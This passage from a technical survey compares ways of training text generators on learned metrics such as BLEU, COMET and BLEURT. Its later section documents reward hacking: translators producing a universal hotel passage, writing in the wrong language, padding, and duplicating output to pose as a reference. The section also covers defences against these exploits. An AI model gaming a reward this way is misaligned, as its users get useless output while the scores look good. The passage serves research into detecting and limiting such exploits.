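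When the metric is treated as a black box, saturation appears as samples that all score about the same. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, saw the variance of their rewards collapse late in training. They added 0.0001 to the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so that it would not magnify noise. This protects only against extreme cases, since even at a standard deviation of 0.001 it shrinks the advantages by just 9%. A developer can instead skip inputs whose samples' scores differ by no more than the metric's noise, or stop training.

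### Compute per sample

A policy gradient needs one forward pass through the metric for each sampled text. Feng and colleagues scored about 105,000 samples, and Ye and colleagues scored 320,000. Backpropagating through the metric takes one forward and one backward pass per text, and the two passes need roughly the same amount of computation because the metric's weights don't change. A relaxation that uses one text per input therefore needs much less computation for the metric than a policy gradient that samples 8 or 16. However, a policy gradient can treat the metric as a black box, which allows the metric to run on another machine.

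Training often takes a modest amount of compute. Feng and colleagues trained for about 13 hours on four Nvidia H800 GPUs, and Ye and colleagues ran GRPO for about 10 hours on eight A100s. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used much smaller translation models, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained only small matrices added to the compressed weights, and needed 4 to 6 GB of memory on one GPU. In 2021, by contrast, Shu and colleagues trained on 16 V100s and needed 80 minutes per 1,000 updates.

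A small learned metric can be enough to train a text generator. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters and was trained on 19,000 rated answers. Li, Chang and colleagues used it in GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The model's average grade rose from 3.59 before training to 3.98, compared with 3.99 when it was trained with a reward model twenty times PrefBERT's size.

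### References

BERTScore, BLEURT and SimiLe all need a reference for each input, so they also depend on how good the references are. In the PrefBERT experiments, the references included Reddit posts and the output of an older language model. Cross-entropy training on them lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's grade from 3.59 to 2.59, which suggests that many of the references were worse than the model's own answers. With BERTScore as the reward, that model's grade fell from 3.59 to 3.49, and the grade of a model half the size fell from 3.21 to 2.47. PrefBERT compares answers with the same references but was trained on human ratings of answer quality, and using it as the reward raised both models' grades.

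Quality estimation removes the need for reference translations. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained on about 1,000 English sentences without their translations. Their reward was the average of COMETKiwi and LaBSE, which measures how close a sentence and its translation lie in a multilingual embedding space. Scores on chrF++, a variant of chrF that was not part of the reward, rose for all 13 target languages. Traditional Chinese had the largest gain, 5.03 points, and Arabic had one of the smallest.

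Training on a learned reward therefore doesn't always reduce overlap with references, although it did for Feng and colleagues' larger model. The starting models may explain the difference, since poor initial translations leave more room for every metric to rise. BLEU for English–Chinese also rose, from 15.90 to 24.32, when Feng and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model with COMETKiwi. Another possible reason is that Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used a KL penalty, while Feng and colleagues set theirs to zero.

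Three passes of supervised training on the translations of the same sentences did better than GRPO on average, but not for every language. For Arabic, supervised training gained 1.27 chrF++ points, compared with 0.10 for GRPO, but for Basque, GRPO was about half a point ahead.

Learned metrics are also less reliable in languages they cover poorly. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tested their reward metrics on six translations of each sentence, ranging from good to bad. For Yoruba, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.94 for LaBSE and 0.81 for COMETKiwi. The six translations differ much more than samples from one model would, which makes the test fairly easy, so COMETKiwi's lower correlation is a concern. The test needs only 50 sentences per language and is worth running before any training.

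Agreement among samples can also substitute for references. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) rewards each output for its similarity to the others drawn for the same input. The better of the method's two versions scored 0.748 on the paper's combined measure of translation quality. Choosing the most typical of several samples at generation time, without any training, scored 0.711, and GRPO with random rewards scored 0.638.

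### Agreement with people on single sentences

Researchers often justify a metric by its correlation with human judgements across whole systems. Ranking outputs for use as a reward is harder, because the metric has to compare several outputs of one model for the same input. Suppose one system's translations are better by 0.1 on average, and the metric's error on each translation has a standard deviation of 0.5. On a single pair, the metric scores the better translation higher only 56% of the time. Averaged over 2,000 sentences with independent errors, it scores the better system higher practically every time.

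Even at the system level, a metric's agreement with human ratings can depend on including weak systems. Shu and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Mathur and colleagues, which found that almost every metric's correlation with human ratings fell to zero or below when only the few best WMT 2019 systems were compared. Samples from one good translation model are likely to be even closer in quality than those systems were.

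A reward that is right only slightly more than half the time can still train a good model. If its errors vary at random from text to text, they add variance to the policy gradient but average out over thousands of inputs. Errors tied to a feature of the text, such as its length or style of wording, don't average out because they push every update in the same direction. A developer choosing a reward should therefore check which texts the metric misjudges as well as how often, for instance by testing whether its errors correlate with length.

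## Policy gradients and relaxations compared on the same task

Most of the studies described so far used only one of the two approaches, each on its own models and data, so their results can't show which is better. A fair comparison needs to start both methods from the same model, train them on the same metric and give them similar amounts of computation. It also needs to give the policy gradient a decent baseline and evaluate the results with a measure other than the training reward. Published comparisons usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions, often to the disadvantage of the policy gradient.

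### Chinese–English translation in 2018

Shao and colleagues, who developed the probabilistic n-gram counts, trained a recurrent translation model with cross-entropy on 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs, then fine-tuned that same model in several ways. The table shows average BLEU on four test sets, with a beam size of ten.

| Training | Score used in training | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|
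| Cross-entropy (starting model) | – | 34.61 |
| REINFORCE | GLEU | 35.16 |
| Minimum risk training | GLEU | 35.30 |
| Smooth score | BLEU | 35.25 |
| Smooth score | GLEU | 35.40 |
| Smooth score | Bigram precision | 36.11 |

Smooth bigram precision beat both sampling methods on all four test sets, by averages of 0.95 and 0.81 points. But smooth BLEU finished between REINFORCE and minimum risk training, and it beat minimum risk training on only two of the four test sets. The closest comparison is with GLEU, which both kinds of method used, although the smooth version keeps only GLEU's precision half. That version led by only 0.10 and 0.24 points.

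Replacing teacher forcing with greedy output gains nearly one BLEU point, but that can't explain the lead over REINFORCE and minimum risk training, because both also train on the model's own text.

Shao and colleagues also tried bigram precision as the reward for REINFORCE and minimum risk training, and found that GLEU worked better, even though bigram precision had done best as a relaxation. Text length may explain the difference, since a policy gradient will reinforce a short sample whose few bigrams all match. The smooth loss doesn't favor short outputs in this way because it never compares outputs of different lengths.

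The paper gives one result per method and doesn't state how many texts the sampling methods drew per sentence. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, scores varied from run to run about six times as much with one sample and no baseline as with five samples, so a lead of less than a point could easily depend on such a setting.

### Parallel translation, with the noise removed in stages

A later study, *Sequence-Level Training for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), gives a much clearer comparison because it reduces the variance of the policy gradient step by step. It uses a parallel model, which chooses every word independently after reading the source. The researchers fine-tuned this model with four policy gradients and with losses that compare expected n-gram counts to the reference's counts.

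The simplest policy gradient is REINFORCE with one sample. The second method gives each word its own reward. The program keeps that word fixed, resamples all the others ten times and averages the ten scores, which removes most of the random variation due to the other words. It can resample them this way because changing one word doesn't affect the probabilities of the rest.

At each position, the third version also computes the contributions of the five most probable words directly and samples only from the remaining words.

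The fourth version relies on the fact that n-gram metrics treat all words missing from the reference alike. If the reference is "the cat sat on the mat", then "is" and "volcano" are equally useless in the third position, since neither can match anything. The program therefore needs one reward estimate for each distinct word in the reference and one more for all other words together. These estimates cover the whole vocabulary, and the only noise left comes from the ten resamplings. However, they require a lot of scoring, since a 25-word reference with no repeated words needs 26 estimates per position, or 6,500 scores for one sentence.

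The table shows BLEU for English–German, the average BLEU over that pair and English–Romanian in both directions, and the time one GPU took to process 64,000 tokens.

| Training | English–German | Average | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (starting model) | 19.51 | 25.6 | 1.2 |
| REINFORCE, one reward per sentence | 23.23 | 27.6 | 2.2 |
| One reward per word | 23.76 | 28.1 | 16.9 |
| Top five words computed directly | 24.68 | 28.8 | 31.3 |
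| Whole vocabulary computed directly | 25.15 | 29.3 | 63.2 |
| Expected single-word counts | 24.75 | 29.1 | 1.5 |
| Expected bigram counts | 25.28 | 29.5 | 7.1 |
| Bigram counts, then the fourth policy gradient | 25.54 | 29.7 | – |

Expected bigram counts beat plain REINFORCE by 1.7 to 2.1 points in every direction. The gap shrank to 0.1 to 0.3 points as the variance of the policy gradient fell, so variance explains most of REINFORCE's disadvantage here.

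The two methods also optimized almost the same objective. The policy gradients used ROUGE-2, which counts shared bigrams. The relaxation's bigram loss counts them too when the output has the same length as the reference, as it did in training. The relaxation averages the counts before clipping them, so it sometimes overestimates the number of matches, but this bias did no visible harm. The choice of metric hardly mattered, since average validation scores with BLEU, GLEU and ROUGE-2 as the reward differed by only 0.06 points.

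The relaxation's main advantage was speed. It matched the best policy gradient in about a ninth of the time per token. Even training on single-word counts, which takes hardly longer than training with cross-entropy, beat the third policy gradient. Combining the two methods worked best. Shao and colleagues first ran 3,000 updates with the bigram loss, which took about six hours on eight GPUs, and then 300 updates with the fourth policy gradient, which took about another six. Running the policy gradient first scored slightly lower on validation data and raised total training time from 37.5 to 63.3 hours.

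The plain REINFORCE row understates how well policy gradients can do, because it used no baseline, not even a leave-one-out average. REINFORCE took less than a third of the bigram loss's time per token, so there was time to draw the extra samples that a leave-one-out average needs.

None of the three improved policy gradients is easy to apply to a left-to-right model, where each word changes the probabilities of all later ones. The fourth also requires a metric that treats all words outside the reference the same. BERTScore and COMET don't, because they score "is" and "volcano" differently.

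### Damaged references

Training with the edit-invariant loss worked on heavily damaged references, where a policy gradient failed. Liu and colleagues compared the two by fine-tuning BART, a pretrained language model, on 29,000 German–English sentence pairs. They published the scores only as curves.

In the sample translations, the model trained with policy gradient rarely produced the blank symbol when 20% of the reference words were blank, while the model trained with cross-entropy had learned to copy it. At 45%, the policy-gradient model lost almost all of the content and left some German words untranslated. When half of the words were repeated, it repeated words too, while the model trained with the edit-invariant loss almost entirely avoided this.

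The edit-invariant loss again did best on real noisy data (German–English sentences collected from the web), and its lead grew with the amount of training data.

The starting point may explain part of the policy gradient's failure. Liu and colleagues used the policy gradient to fine-tune the best cross-entropy model, which had already learned from the damaged references. If a model's samples are nearly all bad, a policy gradient has little to reinforce. The edit-invariant loss was also used after a period of cross-entropy training, but it can raise the probability of a reference word that the model would hardly ever sample.

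The length of the n-grams also matters. Liu and colleagues used validation data to choose the weights in the edit-invariant loss, 0.8 for single words and 0.2 for pairs. If 30% of the words in a reference are blank, 70% of its single words are still intact, but only about 24% of its four-word sequences are. A reward based on ordinary BLEU would therefore lose most of its signal with any estimator. Training the policy-gradient model with a reward for single-word matches would test whether the advantage comes from the relaxation or from the shorter n-grams.

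### GRADE: a large language model and a sentiment reward

The experiments so far relaxed the score, whereas Nel's method, GRADE, relaxes the words with straight-through Gumbel-softmax. Nel used it to train a 4-billion-parameter language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and compared it with a plain Gumbel-softmax version, REINFORCE with a running-average baseline, and PPO. Each run had 250 updates of 16 texts. The reward in the table is the average over 25,000 test reviews.

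| Method | Test reward | Scatter of gradients | KL from starting model | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 | about 10–12 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | near 0 | 1 hour |
| Plain Gumbel-softmax | 0.590 | 68.44 | – | 2 hours |
| PPO | 0.510 | – | falling | 1.5 hours |

Nel tested on so many reviews that the gap of 0.146 between straight-through and REINFORCE can't be due to the choice of test reviews. It could still depend on the training run, because Nel reports only one run per method. The significance tests don't address this, because they compare rewards from successive steps of the same runs.

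#### Gradient scatter

Nel attributes the result mainly to the low gradient scatter, but the 0.003 figure is absolute and depends partly on the scale of the gradients. An estimator that returned a tenth of the true gradient would have a tenth of the scatter without being more informative. The useful quantity is the scatter relative to the average gradient, which Nel doesn't report.

The temperature probably kept the gradients small, because it had fallen only to 1.82 by the end of training. For two competing words, the derivative of the softmax at temperature $\tau$ is at most $1/(4\tau)$, which is 0.14 at $\tau = 1.82$ and 0.5 at $\tau = 0.5$. The experiment therefore covered only temperatures at which straight-through gradients have low variance and high bias.

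Nel also sketches a proof that Gumbel-softmax gradients never vary more than REINFORCE's. The plain version's scatter, more than a thousand times REINFORCE's, contradicts this. The earlier two-word example does too, since at a temperature of 0.1 the Gumbel-softmax gradient had a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.27 for REINFORCE without a baseline.

#### Distance from the starting model

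All four methods had a KL penalty with a strength of 0.1, so each was meant to maximise the reward minus a tenth of the KL divergence. If the KL that Nel plots is the one in this formula, the straight-through model's penalty was 1.0 to 1.2, more than its reward. REINFORCE, which had hardly changed, would then have done better on the stated objective, with a total of about 0.6 compared with about −0.3 for the straight-through model.

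A KL of 10 to 12 is also much more than the task requires. Suppose half of the starting model's continuations are positive. A model that produced only those, with their relative probabilities unchanged, would have a KL of $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. Even if only one continuation in ten were positive, the KL would be 2.3. So the straight-through model has probably changed its writing in ways other than sentiment.

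Nel did not measure quality independently, so we don't know whether those changes made the text worse. The test reward comes from the reward model used in training, a small classifier that Nel built on top of the same language model and trained on 5,000 reviews. A second sentiment classifier and a fluency check would have helped. The test score was 0.077 above the best validation score, which Nel takes as evidence of good generalisation. However, the last 50 steps may account for the difference, because the reward was still rising and validation ran only every 100 steps.

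#### The policy gradients

REINFORCE took half as long as the straight-through method, so in the same two hours it could have made twice as many updates or drawn twice as many samples. Nel drew one text per prompt, which rules out a leave-one-out baseline, and did not include GRPO. All methods used a learning rate of 0.00001. The near-zero KL suggests that this rate was too low for REINFORCE, or that 16 noisy samples per update were too few to move the model steadily in one direction.

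A fairer test would give both methods the same GPU time and compare their rewards at the same KL. It would also use longer texts, since Nel's had at most 64 tokens. The effect of length is hard to predict, because longer texts make REINFORCE noisier but can also make the straight-through gradient unstable.

### Text diffusion models

Text diffusion models avoid much of that instability. They begin with a row of masks and fill in a few positions at each step, using word probabilities that the network predicts for all the masked positions at once. A reward model can receive these predictions as soft tokens, while the generator still receives only masks and real words. The gradient can also stop at the current predictions, so it doesn't pass through a long chain of earlier choices.

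#### Policy gradients without a text probability

Policy gradients are harder to use with diffusion models because they need the log-probability of each sampled text. A left-to-right model computes this in a single pass, but a diffusion model can reach the same text by many routes and doesn't provide the total probability of those routes.

Zekri and Boullé (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, derive a way round this for diffusion models that predict ratios of probabilities. For a text $x$ and another text $y$ that differs from it by one word, such a network outputs $s(x)_y \approx p(y)/p(x)$. If these ratios were exact and available for every $y$, then

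$$\nabla \log p(x) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\, \nabla \log s(x)_y,$$

because the probabilities $p(y)$ sum to one. This expression can replace the missing gradient in REINFORCE.

The weights $p(y)$ are still unknown. Estimating them from the sampled texts would be very noisy, because two samples rarely share a neighbour that differs from each by one word. Zekri and Boullé instead draw extra texts around each $y$ and weight them by the predicted ratios. This estimate has some bias with a finite number of extra texts, but approaches the right value as that number grows. The full method, SEPO, adds clipping and group-standardised rewards, as in GRPO.

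Zekri and Boullé justify using policy gradients by noting that Gumbel-softmax fine-tuning needs a differentiable reward and a lot of memory. However, policy gradients are no longer strictly unbiased when applied to a diffusion model.

#### Both estimators on the same frozen model

Kim's experiments with VGAS isolate the gradient estimator better than any of the training studies. Kim leaves the diffusion model unchanged and uses the gradient only to adjust its token probabilities during generation, so differences in learning rate or training length can't affect the result. The drawback is that the experiments generated DNA, proteins and small molecules. DNA has four letters and proteins have 20 amino acids, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

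Kim tested an earlier steering method, GILC, with a straight-through gradient and with a policy gradient that standardises rewards as GRPO does. VGAS improves both by averaging the straight-through gradient over extra noise draws, giving the policy gradient a leave-one-out baseline, and repeatedly discarding weak candidates during generation. Higher is better in every row of the table.

| Measure | GILC, straight-through | GILC, policy gradient | VGAS, straight-through | VGAS, policy gradient |
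|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA: predicted activity (the reward) | 6.21 | 4.86 | 7.33 | 6.96 |
| DNA: passes an independent predictor | 83.8% | 47.2% | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Protein: predicted stability (the reward) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| Protein: stable and correctly folded | 67.5% | 49.7% | 82.1% | 69.7% |

For DNA and proteins, the straight-through gradient was clearly better at first, but its lead in reward shrank by about two thirds with the improvements. Most of the gain came from discarding weak candidates, which requires only their scores. On DNA, this helped the policy gradient more than the straight-through gradient. Changing the baseline had a smaller effect. With everything else in place, replacing GRPO's standardisation with the leave-one-out average raised the policy gradient's reward from 6.61 to 6.96 for DNA and from 1.04 to 1.12 for proteins.

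The order was reversed when the task was to generate small molecules with a requested chemical property. The policy gradient had the lower error on five of six properties in both GILC and VGAS, although in VGAS it was allowed more reward evaluations for this task. Still, the result shows that a gradient from the reward model doesn't guarantee better guidance, even when the generator and the task are the same.

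This evidence is stronger than GRADE's because it includes scores from an independent DNA predictor that was never used to guide generation. Those scores confirm that the straight-through method's higher reward was not just an artifact of the model that supplied the gradient.

#### Soft and hard inputs to a reward model

For language, the main difficulty is that reward models are trained only on real words. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) weighs the unreliable reward scores that soft tokens produce against the less accurate gradients that straight-through words produce.

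Their method, EntRGi, blends the two inputs separately at each position:

$$e = (1-w)\,e_{\text{soft}} + w\,e_{\text{hard}}, \qquad w = \frac{H(q)}{\log K}.$$

Here $e_{\text{soft}}$ is the expected embedding, $e_{\text{hard}}$ is the embedding of a sampled word, $H(q)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction and $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. When the entropy is very low, the expected embedding is close to that of a real word, so it is safe to use. As the entropy rises, the expected embedding stops resembling any particular word, and the formula gives more weight to the sampled word.

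In practice the blend stays mostly soft. A position with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for "is", "sat" and "volcano" has an entropy of 0.9 out of a maximum of about 11, so the sampled word gets a weight of only 8%. Early in generation, entropy is 4 to 6 and the sampled word's weight is roughly 35 to 55%.

Tejaswi and colleagues steered Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of chatbot prompts. They generated four answers per prompt and scored the best one with both the reward model that had guided generation and a separate judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model. They compared this with generating four answers without guidance and keeping the best, which isn't a policy gradient but, like one, uses only the reward model's scores. The table shows the reward followed by the judge's score, averaged over the three sets at each of two sampling temperatures.

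| Method | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four, no gradient | 1.08 / 3.81 | 3.25 / 4.03 |
| Soft input | 2.07 / 3.94 | 3.90 / 4.07 |
| Hard input, straight-through | 3.11 / 4.03 | 3.53 / 4.05 |
| EntRGi | 3.23 / 4.07 | 4.02 / 4.09 |

Hard inputs did much better than soft ones at the low temperature, but soft inputs did better at the higher temperature. The blend is useful mainly because it did slightly better than either at both temperatures.

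The reward gradient appears to add less at the higher temperature, where the best of four unguided answers scored 4.03 with the judge, only 0.06 below EntRGi. At 0.1, the four unguided answers are probably too similar for picking the best one to help. The guided methods needed far more computation because they ran the reward model forwards and backwards three times at every generation step, while choosing the best of four requires only one score per finished answer. A fair test would give the unguided model as much time as the guided methods, so that it could generate more answers.

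The experiments also suggest a way to relax the requirement for a shared vocabulary. LLaDA, another diffusion model, shares only 45 to 55% of its vocabulary with the reward models. Tejaswi and colleagues replaced the embeddings of unmatched words with zeros, so those words received no gradient. Guidance still helped, and with the smallest reward model, the best answer's reward on one prompt set rose from 1.77 without guidance to 2.80 with EntRGi.

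#### Training on guided text

Tejaswi and colleagues then used guidance for training. Their procedure, RGRL, generates several guided answers to each prompt and updates the model to make all of them more likely. The reward gradient affects which answers the model generates during training, but it doesn't directly update the model's parameters. Every training example is real text rather than a mixture of words.

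After the same number of training steps, RGRL reached higher rewards on both language models than diffu-GRPO, a version of GRPO for diffusion models that uses only scores. The largest gains were 0.90 points for Dream and 0.52 for LLaDA, where the vocabularies didn't match.

RGRL lost most of its advantage when training was measured in time. It converged faster in only one of four settings, because each of its steps includes many passes through the reward model. The same model also supplied both the gradients and the rewards. If the training curves show scores for guided answers, they include the benefit of guidance as well as anything the model has learned. Comparing what the two models have learned would require both to answer new prompts without guidance and a separate judge to score the answers.

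## How models exploit a metric, and how to detect and limit it

Any of these methods can raise a metric's score, but the text doesn't always improve. Sometimes the model has only learned to produce text that the metric overrates, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Why optimisation finds a metric's errors

Developers validate metrics on the output of ordinary systems, such as the translations that teams submit to WMT. A generator can produce many other kinds of text, most of which are missing from the human ratings used to train a learned metric. Gehrmann relates this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A metric may match human preferences well on common texts but diverge from them on rare ones.

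Optimisation can make those rare texts common. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model weights each text's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the text's score. Suppose a nonsense text starts with a probability of one in a million, and the metric scores it 0.3 above ordinary translations. At $\beta = 0.1$ its probability rises to only 1 in 50,000, but at 0.03 it reaches 2%, and at 0.02 it reaches 77%. A check on a few thousand ordinary outputs would almost certainly miss this text, so a metric that correlates very well with human ratings could still train the model to produce mostly nonsense.

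### Word overlap and neural metrics fail differently

A model can exploit BLEU only by producing words that the reference is likely to contain, which typically results in clumsy text. Gehrmann recounts that early rewards based on word overlap led models to write non-fluent text, and that metrics measuring meaning reduced this problem significantly. But some neural metrics give high scores to fluent sentences on unrelated subjects, which score close to zero on BLEU.

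In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned translation models with minimum risk training, using 12 beam-search candidates per sentence and a different metric as the reward in each run. The table shows how English–German scores had changed when each reward peaked. UniTE is a learned metric built on the same pretrained model as COMET, and BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

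| Reward | Its own score | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% |
| UniTE | +19.1% | −31.7% | −11.5% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

The BLEURT-trained model produced a garbled German passage praising a hotel's location and staff for almost any input. Two versions of the passage, which differ in one capital letter, made up 36% of the output for 3,003 test sentences. BLEURT scored the passage 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a". Training on BARTScore for German–English produced long repetitions of "Mallorca!".

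Yan and colleagues trace the hotel passage to the translation data, which contains many similar hotel reviews, so the translator could easily produce such sentences. They suspect that BLEURT fails to penalise these sentences because of its own training data, which came partly from translation corpora. They attribute BARTScore's weakness to its design, because a score based on generation probability is higher for text that is easy to generate. With a recall version of BARTScore, the translator learned a suffix that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

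Training on BLEURT produced universal translations only for translation out of English. Training on BERTScore, COMET or UniTE produced none, but that doesn't prove none exist. BERTScore peaked after 100 updates and BLEURT after 5,750, so a longer run that kept raising BERTScore might still uncover a weakness.

### Wrong languages, copied sources and padding: WALAR

Quality estimation is even easier to exploit, because it has no reference translation to compare with. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used it to train models for languages with little translated text. Their reward was the reference-free 2024 version of MetricX, with scores from −25 to 0. They found five kinds of exploit.

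- **Wrong language.** One English sentence about gymnastics was supposed to become Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36.
- **No translation.** An English paraphrase of the same sentence scored −3.08, and the metric gives a perfect score to an exact copy of the source.
- **Padding.** A Chinese version with an invented clause about concentrating on training scored −2.05, the best of these examples.
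- **Omission.** Other outputs left out essential information.
- **A self-made reference.** MetricX can also take a reference as input. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to write its translation twice, so that the second copy passed for the reference. It did this in every output, but larger models did not.

The next table shows results for one 8-billion-parameter model, LLaMAX3, under three versions of the reward. spBLEU is BLEU computed on multilingual word pieces, and the XCOMET score is zero for any output in the wrong language. Both scores are averages over 1,414 language directions.

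| | Start | Quality estimation only | Plus language check | Full WALAR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 7.67% | 92.43% | 3.96% | 4.44% |
| Tokens per output (references: 62) | 83 | 40 | 79 | 65 |
| spBLEU | 17.3 | 2.4 | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| XCOMET | 65.0 | 0.1 | 71.9 | 71.3 |

Training on quality estimation alone made the model useless as a translator. Its outputs were also short, although the change of language may explain part of this, since tokenisers split rarer languages into more pieces. Adding a language check raised XCOMET above its starting value, but spBLEU fell by four points. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to padding, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the outputs were 27% longer than the references and the starting model's were even longer.

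#### The word-alignment reward and its own loophole

To penalise padding and omissions, Liu and colleagues added a word-alignment score. A multilingual embedding model represents each word of the source $x$ and the translation $y$ as a vector, and a pair of words counts as aligned if each is sufficiently similar to the other. With $m$ source words, $n$ translated words and $|A|$ aligned pairs,

$$P = \frac{|A|}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{|A|}{m}, \qquad r_{\text{align}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

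Invented words lower $P$, and omitted content lowers $R$. But a source word aligns very well with a copy of itself, so this reward encourages the model to leave source words untranslated in the middle of a sentence. GlotLID, the program that identified the output language, often missed such mixtures. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second program, MaskLID, which finds the foreign segments and masks them. The language check and the alignment score then use only the remaining text $y'$, so copied words earn no credit. The final reward is

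$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong,} \\ r_{\text{MetricX}}(x,y) + 20\, r_{\text{align}}(x,y') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the alignment score has a weight of 20, raising it by 0.1 counts as much as avoiding two minor errors on MetricX's scale. On validation data, spBLEU was 12.9 with a weight of 0, 18.3 with 5 and 19.7 with 20. With 25, spBLEU dropped to 16.7 and both neural metrics also fell, perhaps because training had begun to exploit the alignment score.

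#### Results

Liu and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on untranslated news sentences, with eight samples per input. All three models' average scores improved on spBLEU, XCOMET and MetricX. For LLaMAX3, the average grade from Gemini 3 Flash, which was not part of the reward, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. Human annotators preferred the trained model's translation from Azerbaijani to Portuguese in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

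Part of the gain came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues used the same reward to pick the best of 32 samples and trained on those picks with cross-entropy, spBLEU reached 18.8. NLLB, an older translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored higher than any of their models, at 24.3. The wrong-language figures call for some caution because GlotLID was used for both training and measurement.

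### When a learned reward rises and BLEU falls

Reward hacking also affects languages with plenty of data, such as English, Chinese and German. When Ye and colleagues used COMET or COMETKiwi alone as the reward, the learned score kept rising while BLEU fell. They attribute this to vague paraphrases and copied source words. Adding BLEU to the reward prevented the problem.

Such a divergence can suggest reward hacking but doesn't prove it. Shu and colleagues' BLEURT-trained model lost eight BLEU points for Japanese–English, but human raters saw little difference in accuracy. Someone has to read the outputs to tell a free translation from an evasive one.

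Even a sound reward for the translation doesn't constrain other parts of the output. When Ye and colleagues trained a model without first showing it examples of reasoning, three stock sentences soon made up 73% of its reasoning for Chinese–English, although the reward combined several metrics. Reasoning traces stayed short and shallow with or without a KL penalty. Their final reward penalises 20-word sequences repeated within one trace, but it wouldn't penalise a short sentence repeated across thousands of traces.

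### When one reward dominates the sum

Summing rewards protects the model only if each of them influences training. The reward that varies most can dominate, as in the earlier example of BLEU and COMETKiwi. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) found in *MO-GRPO* that models trained with GRPO exploit this imbalance.

Their translation experiments combined BLEURT with a readability score. In one English–Japanese example, the model trained with GRPO wrote a simple English paraphrase instead of a translation. The paraphrase scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. Its BLEURT score was 0.12 higher than the paraphrase's, which was too little to offset the 0.59 difference in readability.

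The same thing happened for English–Chinese, where a Llama model with 3 billion parameters failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of cases before training and 68.7% after GRPO. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation didn't lower this rate, which was then 70.7%.

MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_g = \sum_{i} \frac{R_i(y_g) - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}.$$

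This cut the share of non-Chinese output to 5.6%. A large penalty for non-Chinese text reduced the share further, to 1.2% with plain GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, plain GRPO beat the starting model 33.2% of the time without the penalty and 71.5% with it, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Most of the damage therefore came from non-Chinese output, and penalizing it helped more than rebalancing the rewards.

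Ichihara and colleagues also tried scaling each reward by a fixed mean and standard deviation estimated on older data. This prevented reward hacking too, but performance was slightly lower.

### Do relaxations carry more risk?

An adversarial attack on a neural network computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, then changes the input along that gradient until the network makes a mistake. A relaxation computes the same gradient through the metric and uses it to train the generator, which can raise the probability of words that the generator would hardly ever sample. With soft tokens, the metric may also give a mixture of words a higher score than any real word, as in the earlier example where the relaxed optimum was 1.06.

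Straight-through methods avoid part of this problem because the metric scores real words. Models trained with policy gradients or minimum risk training also learn many exploits, even though these methods don't use the metric's gradient. These methods produced the hotel passage, the wrong languages and the self-made references.

Policy gradients can only reinforce what the model samples. The hotel passage resembled frequent training sentences, and LLaMAX3 wrote in the wrong language 7.67% of the time before training. A policy gradient may therefore be more likely to find exploits that resemble the model's existing outputs, while a relaxation could find stranger ones. This is plausible but needs to be tested in an experiment.

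The right experiment to test whether policy gradients or relaxations are more prone to reward hacking would compare them at equal KL divergence from the starting model, with an independent judge of quality. If the metric scores real text, the model that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL is the same whichever gradient estimator is used. A method that merely trains faster would look more prone to reward hacking if both were stopped after the same number of updates. None of the comparisons described earlier controls for KL. In GRADE, for instance, the KL was about 10 to 12 for the straight-through model and near zero for the REINFORCE model.

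Some indirect evidence suggests that better gradient estimates speed up exploitation. When Ichihara and colleagues increased the GRPO group from two samples to six for English–Japanese, readability rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and BLEURT fell from 0.67 to 0.64. The low variance of relaxed gradients could have a similar effect. However, Kim's straight-through guidance for DNA also did better than the policy gradient on a predictor not used in the guidance. Because exploits may appear early, a developer who uses a relaxation should check real decoded text often.

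### Why a related metric can miss the problem

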